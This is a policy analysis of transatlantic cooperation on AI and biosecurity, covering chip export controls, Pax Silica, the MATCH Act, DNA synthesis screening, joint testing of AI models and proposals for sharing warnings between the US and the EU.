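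Treasury Department rules already prohibit certain American investments in Chinese companies that develop AI trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, mainly on biological sequences, according to Legal 500's *Outbound And Down* (2026). Training Evo 2 took about twice that many. An American investor could therefore break the law by funding a Chinese company to train a similar model, while an American university could train one with federal money without special review.

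### What scientists object to

Scientists complained that the May 2025 order was vague, and many say the same of the policy meant to settle its details. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who supports the policy's aim and has long wanted stricter controls, thinks it could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, believes the government intended to discourage infectious disease research.

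The government's intentions are hard to establish, but the penalties could have that effect anyway. Scientists risk years without funding if they wrongly declare that a project is not covered, and face months of review if they declare that it might be, so their safest choice is to study something else.

ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the health department's introduction to the policy, replies that the policy is "a single, clear standard" in place of several complex and subjective ones, and that it is not meant to impede basic research or work on vaccines and treatments. The policy is certainly more unified than what it replaced, but it is not obviously less subjective, since so much depends on what counts as a significant consequence.

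The prohibition itself may affect few projects. About 20,000 papers use the term "gain of function" in their title or abstract, but *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026), a review by Gene Godbold and colleagues, found only 15 that described experiments meeting the federal criteria for danger. The review came out before the July policy, and dangerous work often goes by other names, so 15 is not a count of all such experiments. Still, the main burden will probably be checking everything else, because institutions with federal funding must compare all their life sciences research with the definitions.

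The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) argues that shutting down the broad categories of research in the policy would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather invest in safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Such investment is a good answer to the risk of accidents but a weaker one to misuse, because a safe laboratory can still publish a method that someone else uses to cause harm.

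Segal also sees the policy as a step towards bringing other countries up to American standards. The government stresses that the policy does not prohibit international collaboration, but the rules do make it more burdensome. Applicants must name their key foreign partners and report changes, and NIH treats most co-authorship with scientists abroad as a sign that part of the project is foreign. An American team that could do the work alone might drop its European partner to avoid the paperwork. The United States would then also lose some influence, because its requirements to stop work and report dangerous results apply only to laboratories that still seek its funding.

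## What the two sides have tried together, and the obstacles they met

Since 2021 the United States and the EU have tried to coordinate technology policy through a joint council, export controls on Russia, a trade framework and an American-led group on AI supply chains. These efforts are the best evidence of what the two sides can agree on and how well their agreements survive a change of government, though none was mainly about biology.

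### The Trade and Technology Council

President Biden and EU leaders created the Trade and Technology Council in June 2021, partly to repair relations after the trade disputes of the first Trump administration. Ministers met six times, first in Pittsburgh in September 2021 and last in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024. Between meetings, officials worked in ten groups. One dealt with export controls and another with technology standards, including those for AI, but none dealt mainly with biosecurity.

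The council's main product on AI was the Joint Roadmap for Trustworthy AI and Risk Management of December 2022, in which the two sides agreed to develop common terms, cooperate on technical standards and track new risks. In 2023 they published a list of 65 AI terms with shared definitions. The council also announced the dialogue between the AI Office and the American institute that became CAISI. This was useful preparation for comparing tests, but it did not oblige either side to change its laws.

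The export control group gave officials a place to compare their rules and discuss new ones. It could not settle the most important dispute of the period, which was over exports of lithography machines to China. The Dutch government licenses those exports, so the United States negotiated with it directly. The group was probably most valuable because its members already knew each other when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

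Calcara and Meyers thought in April 2026 that the council was unlikely to return in its previous form. They were also unsure whether the Trump administration wanted any other forum for aligning policy on AI risks.

### Controls on Russia

Within days of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the US and EU banned most exports of dual-use goods to Russia. They later drew up a Common High-Priority List of goods that Russia needed for its weapons, such as microelectronics and computer-controlled machine tools. They also coordinated sanctions on companies that supplied the Russian military.

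Each side made a legal choice that helped. The EU used sanctions, which require unanimous approval from member states but then apply throughout the EU. This left national licensing offices much less discretion than under the ordinary dual-use regulation. The United States extended its foreign direct product rule to many foreign-made goods bound for Russia but exempted countries that adopted similar controls, including every EU member. A German exporter therefore had to follow German and EU rules but did not need a second licence from Washington for the same sale.

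The US and EU were more successful at agreeing on the controls than at keeping Western chips out of Russia. Russia kept obtaining the chips through traders in third countries, and investigators kept finding them in missiles and drones.

Neither side appears to have dismantled its controls, but they no longer share a view of Russia. Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026) quotes the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, as writing that Europeans are suspicious because the United States appears accommodating to President Putin. In November 2026, President Trump met Putin and President Xi at a summit in Shenzhen. The EU's sanctions also lapse unless all members regularly agree to renew them.

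### The trade framework of August 2025

The joint statement of 21 August 2025 was mainly about tariffs. The United States would charge no more than 15 per cent on most European goods, and the EU would remove its remaining tariffs on American industrial goods. In the same statement, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to avoid "technology leakage to destinations of concern". The United States would try to facilitate the chip exports once those requirements were in place.

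At an assumed $40,000 per chip, $40 billion would buy a million chips, about 20 times what the AI diffusion rule would have allowed a middle-tier country such as Poland without extra assurances. Within months, the United States had gone from limiting European purchases to asking for more. However, both terms are statements of intention. Companies and national governments buy most of the chips, so the Commission cannot guarantee the purchases. The statement also did not specify the security requirements or name the destinations of concern.

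The tariff terms have advanced furthest, but the EU's negotiators took nine months to agree on the laws to implement them. Meanwhile, President Trump accused the EU of not keeping its word, announced that he would raise tariffs on European cars and lorries to 25 per cent, and set a deadline of 4 July 2026, according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea's *Εμπόριο ΕΕ-ΗΠΑ* (2026). The EU then approved the laws with safeguards. The Brussels Times' *EU removes industrial tariffs on US goods, but adds safeguards to pact* reports that the EU can suspend its concessions if the United States breaks its commitments, and that the main law expires at the end of 2029. If American tariffs on European steel and aluminium are still above 15 per cent on 31 December 2026, the Commission can withdraw the EU's concessions on those metals, according to Insider.gr's *Η ΕΕ εγκρίνει την εμπορική συμφωνία με τις ΗΠΑ* (2026).

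The two sides do not appear to have published any common requirements on technology leakage. By late November 2026 they were arguing publicly about chipmaking machines.

### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure AI's supply chain, from minerals to chips. Its signatories promise, among other things, to cooperate in enforcing their own policies to protect sensitive technologies. Jacob Helberg, the American official who designed it, has presented it as an alternative to initiatives that emphasise "digital sovereignty", according to Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026).

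The EU was not a member of the American initiative Pax Silica in April 2026. Calcara and Meyers could not tell whether Washington had excluded it, perhaps because of EU AI regulation, or whether European governments had chosen to stay out. They wrote that Sweden and Greece had already signed, but the Polish article *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*, from XYZ.pl, lists Greece among those that signed in June.

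Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted the EU to join Pax Silica so that it could present a united front to Washington, as Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* reports. France and several others asked whether membership would limit the EU's freedom to set its own export controls and screen foreign investment. The Commission replied that the alliance's declaration was not legally binding. It also planned to ask Washington to confirm that the EU would have access to advanced chips without export restrictions, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join US*.

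The Commission signed Pax Silica, a US-led chip pact, for the EU in June 2026, and Germany and the Netherlands also signed. Supporters argued that Europe makes too few advanced chips to act alone and could better influence the rules as a member. Critics replied that Europe was giving up autonomy for what The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact* called "a seat at a table Washington built and chairs".

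The next dispute came less than five months after this agreement. In November the United States proposed to widen Pax Silica into an economic security pact. EU countries objected to the proposal's vague definitions, the risk to their regulatory autonomy and the American term "super intelligence", according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). The definitions are broad. In the text that Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints, "sensitive technologies" include goods, software, materials and knowledge.

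Ten governments signed the resulting San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, but neither the EU nor any of its members did. The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* lists the five working groups the signatories propose. One would cover AI security and resilience, but none is specifically about biology. As of December 2026, the EU remains a member of Pax Silica but has not accepted its newest commitments.

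### Unpredictable American policy

Calcara and Meyers identify three barriers to closer cooperation on AI. One is that European governments cannot predict what the United States will do. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. By July it had reversed the decision, reportedly in return for 15 per cent of the sales. In November the president said that Nvidia's most advanced chips would be only for American companies, less than three months after the EU announced a plan to buy $40 billion of American chips. Data centres in allied countries can still buy Nvidia's most advanced chips, but a European company planning a data centre at the time could not have known that it would be able to.

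If unpredictability were the main problem, however, Europeans should welcome American policy when Congress writes it into law. They have done the opposite with the MATCH Act, a bill that senators from both parties introduced in April 2026. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, sets out its terms:

- The US government would have 150 days, and in some cases up to 90 more, to persuade allies to match its controls on chipmaking equipment.
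- If diplomacy failed and further delay would harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict foreign suppliers itself.
- The restrictions would cover many of ASML's older machines, as well as repairs and software updates at certain Chinese factories.

The bill's supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. In early December, Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reported that Congress was due to decide within weeks. A statute would be harder for a president to trade away in a deal with Beijing. European governments still oppose the bill because they would lose control over decisions about their companies. More consistent American policy would help them plan, but would not be enough to bring agreement.

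### Divided European views of China

European governments also disagree about how far to treat China as a threat, whereas Washington openly treats it as one. Calcara and Meyers see this as a barrier because the EU has no common policy to negotiate with. China is a large customer for some European companies, and many European governments worry more about Russia. Dutch policy is ambivalent. The Netherlands restricts what ASML can sell to China, yet its foreign minister spoke against the MATCH Act on a visit to Beijing in November 2026. According to *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*, an article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, he and his Chinese counterpart also reaffirmed the importance of the two countries' consultations on export controls.

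But Europe can unite on this subject. Fakti.bg's *EU opposes US over chip exports* reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch position on the MATCH Act when EU trade ministers met on 30 November. After the ministers spoke with the American trade representative, Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". Calcara and Meyers expect unity to give Europe more influence, and this may be an example. However, the ministers united to resist an American control and did not agree on what Europe should sell to China.

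Other American partners also hedge between Washington and Beijing. Australia and Singapore were both discussing AI cooperation with Beijing within days of signing the San Francisco Declaration, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*. Kazakhstan belongs both to Pax Silica and to a rival organisation that China launched in July 2026. Governments can evidently sign a non-binding text with Washington without sharing its view of China, but they are more likely to need a shared view to agree on binding controls that cost their companies money.

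### The weight of allies' interests

According to Calcara and Meyers, the remaining barrier is that Washington gives little weight to its allies' interests and treats them as "export destinations". They say the problem predates President Trump's return. The Biden administration offered large subsidies for chips and green technology to attract foreign companies to the United States, and Europeans complained that nobody had consulted them. American officials also reportedly considered applying the foreign direct product rule to the Netherlands if it did not tighten its controls on ASML.

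Some Europeans suspected that the real aim was to help American toolmakers, because several of them regularly received licences to sell to China while the Dutch government restricted ASML. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch politician, similarly objects to the MATCH Act, saying it makes no sense for Washington to block European machines while some American companies sell AI chips to China.

The suspicion of favouritism towards American companies does not fit the MATCH Act very well, because the bill would also affect Applied Materials, an American toolmaker that gets a larger share of its revenue from China than ASML does. The bill's sponsors do want fairer competition between toolmakers, but that is different from favouring American ones.

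The Russia controls are a stronger counterexample to the general claim. The United States exempted its allies from its extraterritorial rule because they had adopted similar controls. The MATCH Act likewise exempts allies that match American controls. But in 2022 the EU wanted the controls on Russia anyway. The United States seems to accommodate allies once they agree with its aims, so a government that disagrees has little reason to expect the same treatment.

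### The American case against Europe

American officials can fairly reply that Europe has profited from their restraint. Chinese companies' share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024, while the United States was tightening its own controls. By one estimate, Chinese factories now have at least 340 of the deep ultraviolet machines that the MATCH Act targets, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, uses such machines to make AI processors for Huawei.

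Šefčovič says of European controls that "there is no leakage". This may be true if leakage means illegal sales, but the American complaint is that too many legal sales help China make AI chips. European officials could better reply that China's share of ASML's revenue fell to 19 per cent in the first nine months of 2026. Industry insiders also think that only about 40 per cent of the advanced chips made this way are usable, compared with the usual 80 per cent, though a government that badly wants the chips may accept the waste.

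Washington's second complaint is about enforcement. Some European countries have no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, some enforce their export controls less well than others, and some do not help to monitor where goods end up. Calcara and Meyers, who are otherwise critical of American policy, think the EU should recognise this concern. If the United States exports more AI technology to its allies, it will depend more on them to stop chips and model weights from going further.

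The EU is also a difficult negotiating partner. When American officials discuss export controls directly with the Dutch or German government, Europeans complain that they are sidelining the EU, even though national governments issue the licences. Even where the EU has the power to act, as with tariffs, it took most of a year to pass laws it had promised in a short statement. American critics also point out that European countries underinvested in defence for decades, which makes it harder for them to claim an equal say over the security policy that protects them.

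### Objections to European AI law

The Trump administration objects to the EU's regulation of AI. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. On 25 August, four days after the joint trade statement, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports for countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. European officials would prefer to keep chip exports separate from digital taxes and rules. If Trump carried out his threat, a European government could lose access to chips because of a law unrelated to how well it guards them.

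The American objection has some merit. American companies make most of the leading general-purpose models, so they bear most of the cost of the AI Act. Europe has few such developers, so it has less to lose if the rules are too strict. American companies also have to satisfy a regulator that American voters did not choose. The Dutch government makes much the same complaint about the MATCH Act.

An American developer can avoid most of its duties under the AI Act by staying out of the European market. The MATCH Act, however, is a bill that would apply to the Dutch company ASML's sales in China even if ASML stayed out of the American market.

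The US and EU disagree less about the practice of testing than about its politics. Leading American developers signed the EU's Code of Practice, and the White House accord asks for similar controls. The main dispute is whether a government should be able to compel a company to adopt such controls, and whether a foreign government may do so.

American officials will be more reluctant to share biological test results with the AI Office if Washington regards it as a hostile regulator. Designating ESM3 would also probably revive the dispute, since its developer is American. The dispute is much less likely to affect DNA screening, because the Trump administration has imposed detailed screening duties of its own and can hardly object to the idea that DNA suppliers should check their orders.

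### Why coordination on Russia worked

In 2022 the EU and the United States had the same target and wanted the same result. The EU's members had disagreed about Russia for years, and some still did, but the invasion made it possible for them to agree within days. Few European technology companies depended on Russian customers, so the controls on technology were cheap compared with similar ones on China. (Giving up Russian energy cost Europe far more, which suggests that governments will accept a high price when a threat is close enough.)

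Officials could also see where the controls were failing, because investigators who took apart captured missiles could identify the chips inside and sometimes the traders who had supplied them. They have no such test for the controls on China because, as Calcara and Meyers point out, nobody can know how Chinese technology would have developed without American restrictions. Supporters and critics of the restrictions can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same Chinese chip.

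For AI chips, most of these conditions are missing. Europeans do not agree that China is an adversary, ASML would lose a lot of revenue, and the United States sells China some of the chips its controls are meant to block. The EU could in theory use sanctions law again, but it would need a unanimous vote to act against one of its largest trading partners.

The two sides do share an aim in biology. Neither gains if a terrorist makes a virus, and neither has an industry that depends on selling DNA to suspicious customers. Screening costs suppliers money, but far less than ASML would lose by leaving China. Biology has had no event like the invasion, though, and governments would be foolish to wait for one. Feedback is also slow, because a supplier that fills a dangerous order may never learn that it did. Sanctions law is of limited use because it targets named countries, companies and people,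 and the next attacker is probably not on any list.

The Australia Group may therefore be a better precedent for biosecurity than the Russia controls. Its members have agreed on common lists for four decades, through many changes of government and without a common enemy. But it has been slow to deal with AI models, and its controls do not apply to orders within a country.

### Rival states and unknown attackers

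Chip controls mainly restrict sales by the buyer's country. A data centre operator in Finland can buy chips that one in China cannot, because the US government regards China as a rival. Restricting sales by country makes little sense for synthetic DNA, because someone planning an attack might live in Ohio or Lyon, have a university address and hold a US or EU passport. Suppliers have to assess each customer and order, whatever the country.

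Chip controls are meant to exclude China, so a group of friendly governments is a reasonable way to organise them, but excluding China from DNA screening would leave out about a third of the world's suppliers. A group like Pax Silica could help its members share screening methods, but it could not cover those suppliers, and Chinese officials would be unlikely to adopt a standard that seemed part of a campaign against their country.

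American policy partly mixes these targets. The 2025 controls on laboratory instruments are mostly about military competition with China, and the July 2026 research policy bars funding even for harmless work in countries of concern. In those areas, biology raises the same political problem as chips. For example, a European university with many Chinese partners might have to choose between them and an American grant.

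| Obstacle | AI chips and chipmaking machines | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable US policy | Serious: rules on sales to China have changed repeatedly and could change again in a deal | Serious: screening and research rules depend on presidential policy, though the Australia Group's lists have been stable |
| Divided European views of China | Serious: China is both the target and a large customer | Slight for DNA screening; greater for joint research and laboratory exports |
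| Little weight for allies' interests | Serious: US law can reach a European company's sales to China | Moderate: US funding rules apply only to laboratories that take the money |
| US objections to AI law | Moderate: the president has threatened to limit chip exports in response | Serious for testing models; slight for DNA screening |
| Different targets | Both sides must agree to treat China as a rival | They need no common enemy, but they do need Chinese suppliers to screen |

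The disputes over ASML's revenue and over whether to treat China as a rival affect chips but hardly DNA screening, while unpredictable US policy affects both. A European DNA supplier that invests in meeting NSTM-6 cannot be sure that the next US president will keep it, just as a data-centre operator cannot be sure which chips it may buy.

A dispute over chips could still damage cooperation on biology. France's trade minister said on 30 November that the EU would "have a response" if the MATCH Act hurt European companies, according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*. The US Commerce Department oversees both export controls and NIST, which will test DNA screeners, so a breakdown in relations with the department could delay talks on export controls and DNA screening. So far, technical work on biology has continued during such disputes. American and European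 officials both attended the Australia Group's meeting in Paris in June 2026, a few weeks before President Trump's tariff deadline.

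## Proposals for joint action

A joint measure is worth pursuing if it closes a real gap, both sides can lawfully adopt it, someone will pay for it, and it can continue despite a dispute over another issue, such as ASML's sales to China. Few proposals do well on all four criteria.

In August, RAND (2026) published a strategy by Steph Guerra and colleagues for preventing biological disasters at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic. It distinguishes three dangers: AI could help someone acquire a biological weapon, get around controls on materials, or design an agent that does not exist in nature. The strategy combines nine measures because an attacker might get past any one of them. If each measure independently stopped 30 per cent of attempts, only about 4 per cent would get past all nine (0.7<sup>9</sup>). In practice more would get through, because a single advantage, such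 as a job in a good laboratory, can get an attacker past several measures at once.

American and European officials need to act together only on measures that an attacker can avoid by going to the other side of the Atlantic, or that one side cannot carry out alone. The main proposals would need these legal acts:

| Proposal | American act | European act | Who would pay most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition of DNA screening | HHS and NIST accept European tests | A certification scheme in EU law, then an agreement with Washington | Suppliers and testing bodies |
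| Joint model evaluations | Commerce and State Department authorisations for vetted experts | A confidentiality arrangement that covers CAISI | Developers and testing bodies |
| Control-list entry for biological AI models | Commerce Department rule | Update of the common dual-use list | Developers that keep their weights private |
| Shared warnings | Rules on what the FBI may pass on | Rules on what national contact points may pass on | Police, and customers whom suppliers wrongly report |
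| Chip club | New licensing rules, perhaps a statute | Consent of the governments that issue licences | Makers of chips and chipmaking machines |

### Accepting each other's DNA screening certificates

Mutual recognition is an agreement by which each side accepts the other's certificates or tests as meeting its own rules. It would spare a German DNA supplier from proving the same thing to NIST and to a European authority. The two sides would have to take several steps:

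1. They agree on what a screener must detect and how many mistakes it may make.
2. They build a test set of dangerous sequences, altered versions of them, and harmless sequences that look similar.
3. Each side appoints bodies to run the test and satisfies itself that the other's are competent.
4. Each side changes its rules to accept the other's certificates. HHS could then list a supplier whose screener had passed a European test, and a European inspector could rely on NIST's.
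5. They repeat the test as threats change, and withdraw certificates from screeners that fail.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes voluntary technical standards, could help with the first step. Its ISO 20688-2:2024 already covers screening. Mehta and Hopkins recommend aligning American purchasing rules with this standard so that a supplier could use one certificate in many countries. NIST chairs the American group that advises the ISO committee responsible for it and could promote its own methods there.

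But an ISO standard is not enough on its own, because two suppliers could both follow it while flagging different sequences. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* points out that companies have drawn up their lists of sequences of concern independently, so a customer can try several companies in the hope that one will not flag an order. The standard may also differ from NSTM-6 in scope. According to its title, it covers gene fragments, genes and genomes, whereas NSTM-6 applies to pieces as short as 50 nucleotides.

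A common list would address this, but it should be a minimum that either side can add to. If the lists had to be identical, neither side could add a newly discovered toxin until the other agreed. With a minimum list, the United States could add the toxin for its own grantees at once, although a German supplier would then face two standards for that toxin until the EU added it too.

The shared test set would have to be secret, because a published one would show attackers what screeners look for and let software makers prepare for the test. It would also need regular additions as AI-designed sequences expose new gaps in screening software. Hindustan Times argues that someone must pay for this maintenance as well as the first approval. Monrad and colleagues want 90 per cent of suppliers to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests by 2030. Officials could measure progress towards that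 goal in both the US and the EU only if the two used comparable tests.

The main obstacle is that Europe has no certificate for the United States to recognise. The draft Biotech Act, which Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt in 2027, does not provide for one. Parliament and the Council could add certification while they negotiate. Alternatively, the Commission's guidance could treat NIST's verification as good evidence that a supplier's software works. That would need no treaty and cost Europe little, but European screening would then depend on an American algorithm and an American agency's budget.

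Mutual recognition would also leave some duplication, because suppliers would still have to follow both sides' rules on customers, records and reports. A certificate can show that software finds dangerous sequences, but not that a particular customer has a legitimate need for them.

Drug factory inspections offer an encouraging precedent, though cooperation on them developed slowly. The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections, but regulators made little use of the agreement until they revised it in 2017. The US Food and Drug Administration then assessed each member state's inspectors, finishing in 2019. There are far fewer DNA suppliers than drug makers, but DNA screening would also rely on European national authorities whose work American officials would want to check.

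Mehta and Hopkins suggest negotiating mutual recognition in trade talks and name the Trade and Technology Council, which has not met since April 2024. Technical agencies could do much of the preparation without the Council. The final agreement would probably need political approval, so it could become a bargaining chip in a tariff dispute. Once it was in force, suppliers on both sides would have a commercial reason to defend it.

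### Could the American market spread screening by itself?

Mehta and Hopkins also argue that screening could spread with little diplomacy. They estimate that US customers buy 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA. Foreign suppliers that want to sell to them would have to meet US requirements, so US rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders.

This argument assumes that the rules cover the whole American market. NSTM-6, which the White House issued after Mehta and Hopkins wrote their article, covers only buyers with federal life sciences funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25 per cent of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. Even if federally funded buyers placed three-quarters of all American orders, the policy would directly govern only 23 to 30 per cent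 of world purchases. The real share is probably lower, because drug companies are major buyers and pay for much of their DNA themselves.

The policy's indirect effects could be larger. Eurofins Genomics, part of a European laboratory group, states in its *US framework for nucleic acid synthesis screening compliance* that it follows the 2024 American rules, which suggests that access to American customers influences suppliers. But an international group might ensure that only the subsidiary serving American universities meets the rules.

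Two large Chinese suppliers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, already belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and attest that they screen, according to Mehta and Hopkins. Small suppliers with no American customers are harder to persuade. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers have screening that outsiders can identify, though some of the rest may screen without saying so.

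Congress could make the market-access argument much stronger by passing S. 3741, the Senate's screening bill. Suppliers would then have to screen to sell to American drug companies as well as universities. The United States could do this even during a severe trade dispute, because it doesn't need European agreement.

Europeans might suspect a commercial motive. Nearly all independent screening companies are American, and Mehta and Hopkins want tax incentives and export credits to help these companies sell abroad. European regulators could address this by accepting any tool that passes the test, including the free ones from IBBIS and SecureDNA, both based in Switzerland.

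### Testing models together

Joint evaluations would let American and European officials learn about a dangerous model at the same time and share the few specialists who can test one. INHR recommends that each government name an official technical contact and share best practices for testing. It also recommends testing AI models together with the robots and other tools they can operate, because a model that seems safe alone may be more dangerous when connected to an automated laboratory.

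CAISI and the AI Office could start by each running the same test and telling each other only which models crossed an agreed threshold. They would still need a lawful way to share companies' confidential information. To reassure developers who fear fines, the two bodies could agree to use shared results only for safety, but a regulator could hardly promise to ignore evidence that a model on its market was dangerous.

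Bloomfield and colleagues propose a licence exemption for vetted foreign testers, which would be easier to adopt. The United States could do so alone, and American developers would benefit, so the exemption should survive a dispute with the EU. The developers would pay for vetting and record-keeping, and the government would pay for audits. A European virologist could then join a test in San Francisco within days, but the AI Office would learn nothing from her work unless the company or CAISI chose to share it.

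The exemption is still worthwhile because better testing of an American model also protects Europeans who will use the model or be affected by it.

### A control-list entry for biological AI models

Members of the Australia Group could agree to control exports of the weights of the most dangerous biological AI models. The US Commerce Department and the European Commission could then add the same entry to their export control lists. The group has continued to operate despite many political disputes, so the control would probably last.

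It would not close much of the gap, however, because export law exempts published models. It would mainly burden developers that keep their weights private, and these are often the more careful ones. A broad entry could even encourage a university to publish a model early to avoid applying for licences.

The group's members would also have to define what counts as a dangerous model. A threshold based on computation would miss small but dangerous models. A threshold based on ability would require an agreed test, which does not exist. A definition based on training data would track the danger more closely, but officials would have to know what data a developer had used.

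Diplomats cannot settle such definitions without biologists and AI engineers. The German Marshall Fund's *Operational Biosecurity Diplomacy* therefore proposes to bring technical experts into diplomatic and security work more systematically. This needs no new law and little money, and the experts could keep talking even if ministers stopped. It might prevent governments from adopting a control that is easy to avoid, though it would not close any gap by itself.

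As a more modest first step, the Australia Group could issue guidance. It already suggests that governments warn companies about fermenters too small for the control list. It could similarly advise developers of closed biological models to check who wants a copy and to ask for official advice about suspicious requests. Members could learn from those requests before writing a binding control-list entry.

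### Sharing warnings

If a supplier in Boston refuses an order, the buyer could try a supplier in Munich the next day. Under NSTM-6, the screener reports the first order to the FBI, but the Munich company may know nothing about it. Suppliers usually need several days to make a gene, so a warning from the FBI to the German police could still arrive in time, while a monthly exchange of reports would be too slow.

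Police forces already have legal channels for sharing these reports. Europol, the EU's police agency, has had an agreement with the United States on exchanging personal data since 2002, and a later EU-US agreement protects data exchanged for law enforcement. The two sides would mainly need to decide which reports to send, how quickly, and who may see them. European contact points would first need a legal duty to collect reports, which the Biotech Act would create. Much police cooperation happens below ministerial level, so it may continue when political relations are bad.

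Monrad and colleagues think it is increasingly important to have ways of reporting signs of misuse to the police. They also want to secure contract laboratories, automated laboratories and sellers of live pathogens. Someone who cannot buy a gene might ask one of these businesses to do part of the work, and a report from that business could clarify an otherwise ambiguous DNA order.

Sharing reports would miss a buyer who ordered half of a dangerous sequence in Boston and the other half in Munich if neither half triggered a flag. To detect this, someone would have to compare ordinary orders from different suppliers, including orders placed by competing drug companies. Encrypted comparison might make that acceptable, but a system covering all suppliers would be much harder to build than a police contact list.

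AI companies could also warn each other about possible misuse. Anthropic published its five cases without naming the scientists, which was fair to people whose intentions it did not know, but it meant that other companies could not use the report to recognise the same users. Companies could share account details and methods of evasion through a confidential channel, within the limits of privacy law. In the chikungunya case, such a warning would have helped only if the companies with more permissive models had been willing to act on it.

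Mistakes in shared threat reports would most likely harm scientists with unusual but legitimate projects. If a scientist moved from Boston to Munich, a false report could delay her work in both places. The US and EU would therefore need to label unproven suspicions, correct errors and delete old reports. INHR recommends institutionalising information sharing about threats but leaves these details to governments.

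### Clubs aimed at China

A wider club of democracies could give its members a say in one another's export licences for chips, which they now lack. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies had such a body, CoCom, in which a member needed the others' consent to sell controlled goods to the Soviet bloc. A similar club today would need the Netherlands and Japan for chipmaking machines, South Korea for memory chips, and Taiwan for manufacturing.

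If the club's members followed common rules, a Chinese buyer refused a machine by one member could no longer get it from another. But the US government would have to let Europeans object to Nvidia's sales to China, and the Dutch government would have to accept American objections to ASML's. Both companies could lose revenue, and every new deal between the US and China would strain the club. The club would also need help from transit countries such as the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy.

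A chip club would do little against biological misuse in the near term, since biological models need relatively few chips. The case for such a club therefore depends on competition between states.

In *Allies in Innovation*, Rostoum (2026) similarly argues for a formal US-EU partnership in biotechnology. She says the two sides must connect their research, capital and manufacturing before China gains irreversible dominance. The barriers she lists are differing regulations, uncoordinated funding, fragmented standards, tariff disputes and an American trade investigation into European drug prices.

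A US-EU partnership could pay for shared standards and test laboratories to support DNA screening. Governments could leave the screening to a separate technical body open to suppliers from any country, so that Chinese suppliers remain willing to take part.

### Global rules, and the argument for waiting

Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission called for global rules on AI in September 2026. POLITICO Europe reported her remarks in Dublin, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială*. She said that the EU requires companies to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of a model, but that no such rule applies worldwide. Axadle Times also quotes her calling cyber and biological risks "very serious topics". Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, has said he wants an international AI safety body like the one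 for nuclear energy.

The White House launched the Carolina Principles on 1 September, urging governments not to create new AI rules or regulators, according to The Next Web's *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*. Andrew Puzder, the American ambassador to the EU, favours cooperation on AI but not regulation that would stop American companies from outpacing China. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons* that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the council later that month to support such a ban.

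A few weeks earlier, James Lewis had argued in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that calls for an international agreement were premature. Some of his premises are much stronger than others.

Lewis first argues that the Cuban Missile Crisis led to decades of arms control because both superpowers dreaded another world war, and he sees no such shared view of AI. There is some evidence that experts share one. Chinese and Russian institutes endorsed INHR's recommendations, and NTI and a Chinese arms control association jointly declared that nobody should create mirror organisms. But these groups cannot commit their governments, so Lewis is right that political agreement is still missing.

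He adds that governments must want to act on the risk. He doubts that Russia and China do, and warns that China might use negotiations to slow American progress. ChinaTalk replies that DNA screening would not require either country to give up a core interest, and recommends putting it on the agenda of US-China talks. China could hardly use a DNA screening requirement to hold back American AI.

Lewis also believes that every additional participant makes agreement harder, and that the UN is therefore the wrong place to start. Yet he thinks an agreement without China would have limited value. A US-EU agreement on screening could later admit others that passed the same tests. It would have some value even before they joined, because it would stop buyers from evading one side's checks by ordering from the other.

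His point about thresholds is stronger. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an export control group, can define a missile by its range and payload, but nobody knows how to define a dangerous AI model in a way that will last. This is a good reason to delay a treaty limiting models, and an equally good reason to delay adding them to the Australia Group's export control list. The problem matters less for DNA screening, because officials can specify the length of order that must be screened and test whether a supplier catches a dangerous sequence.

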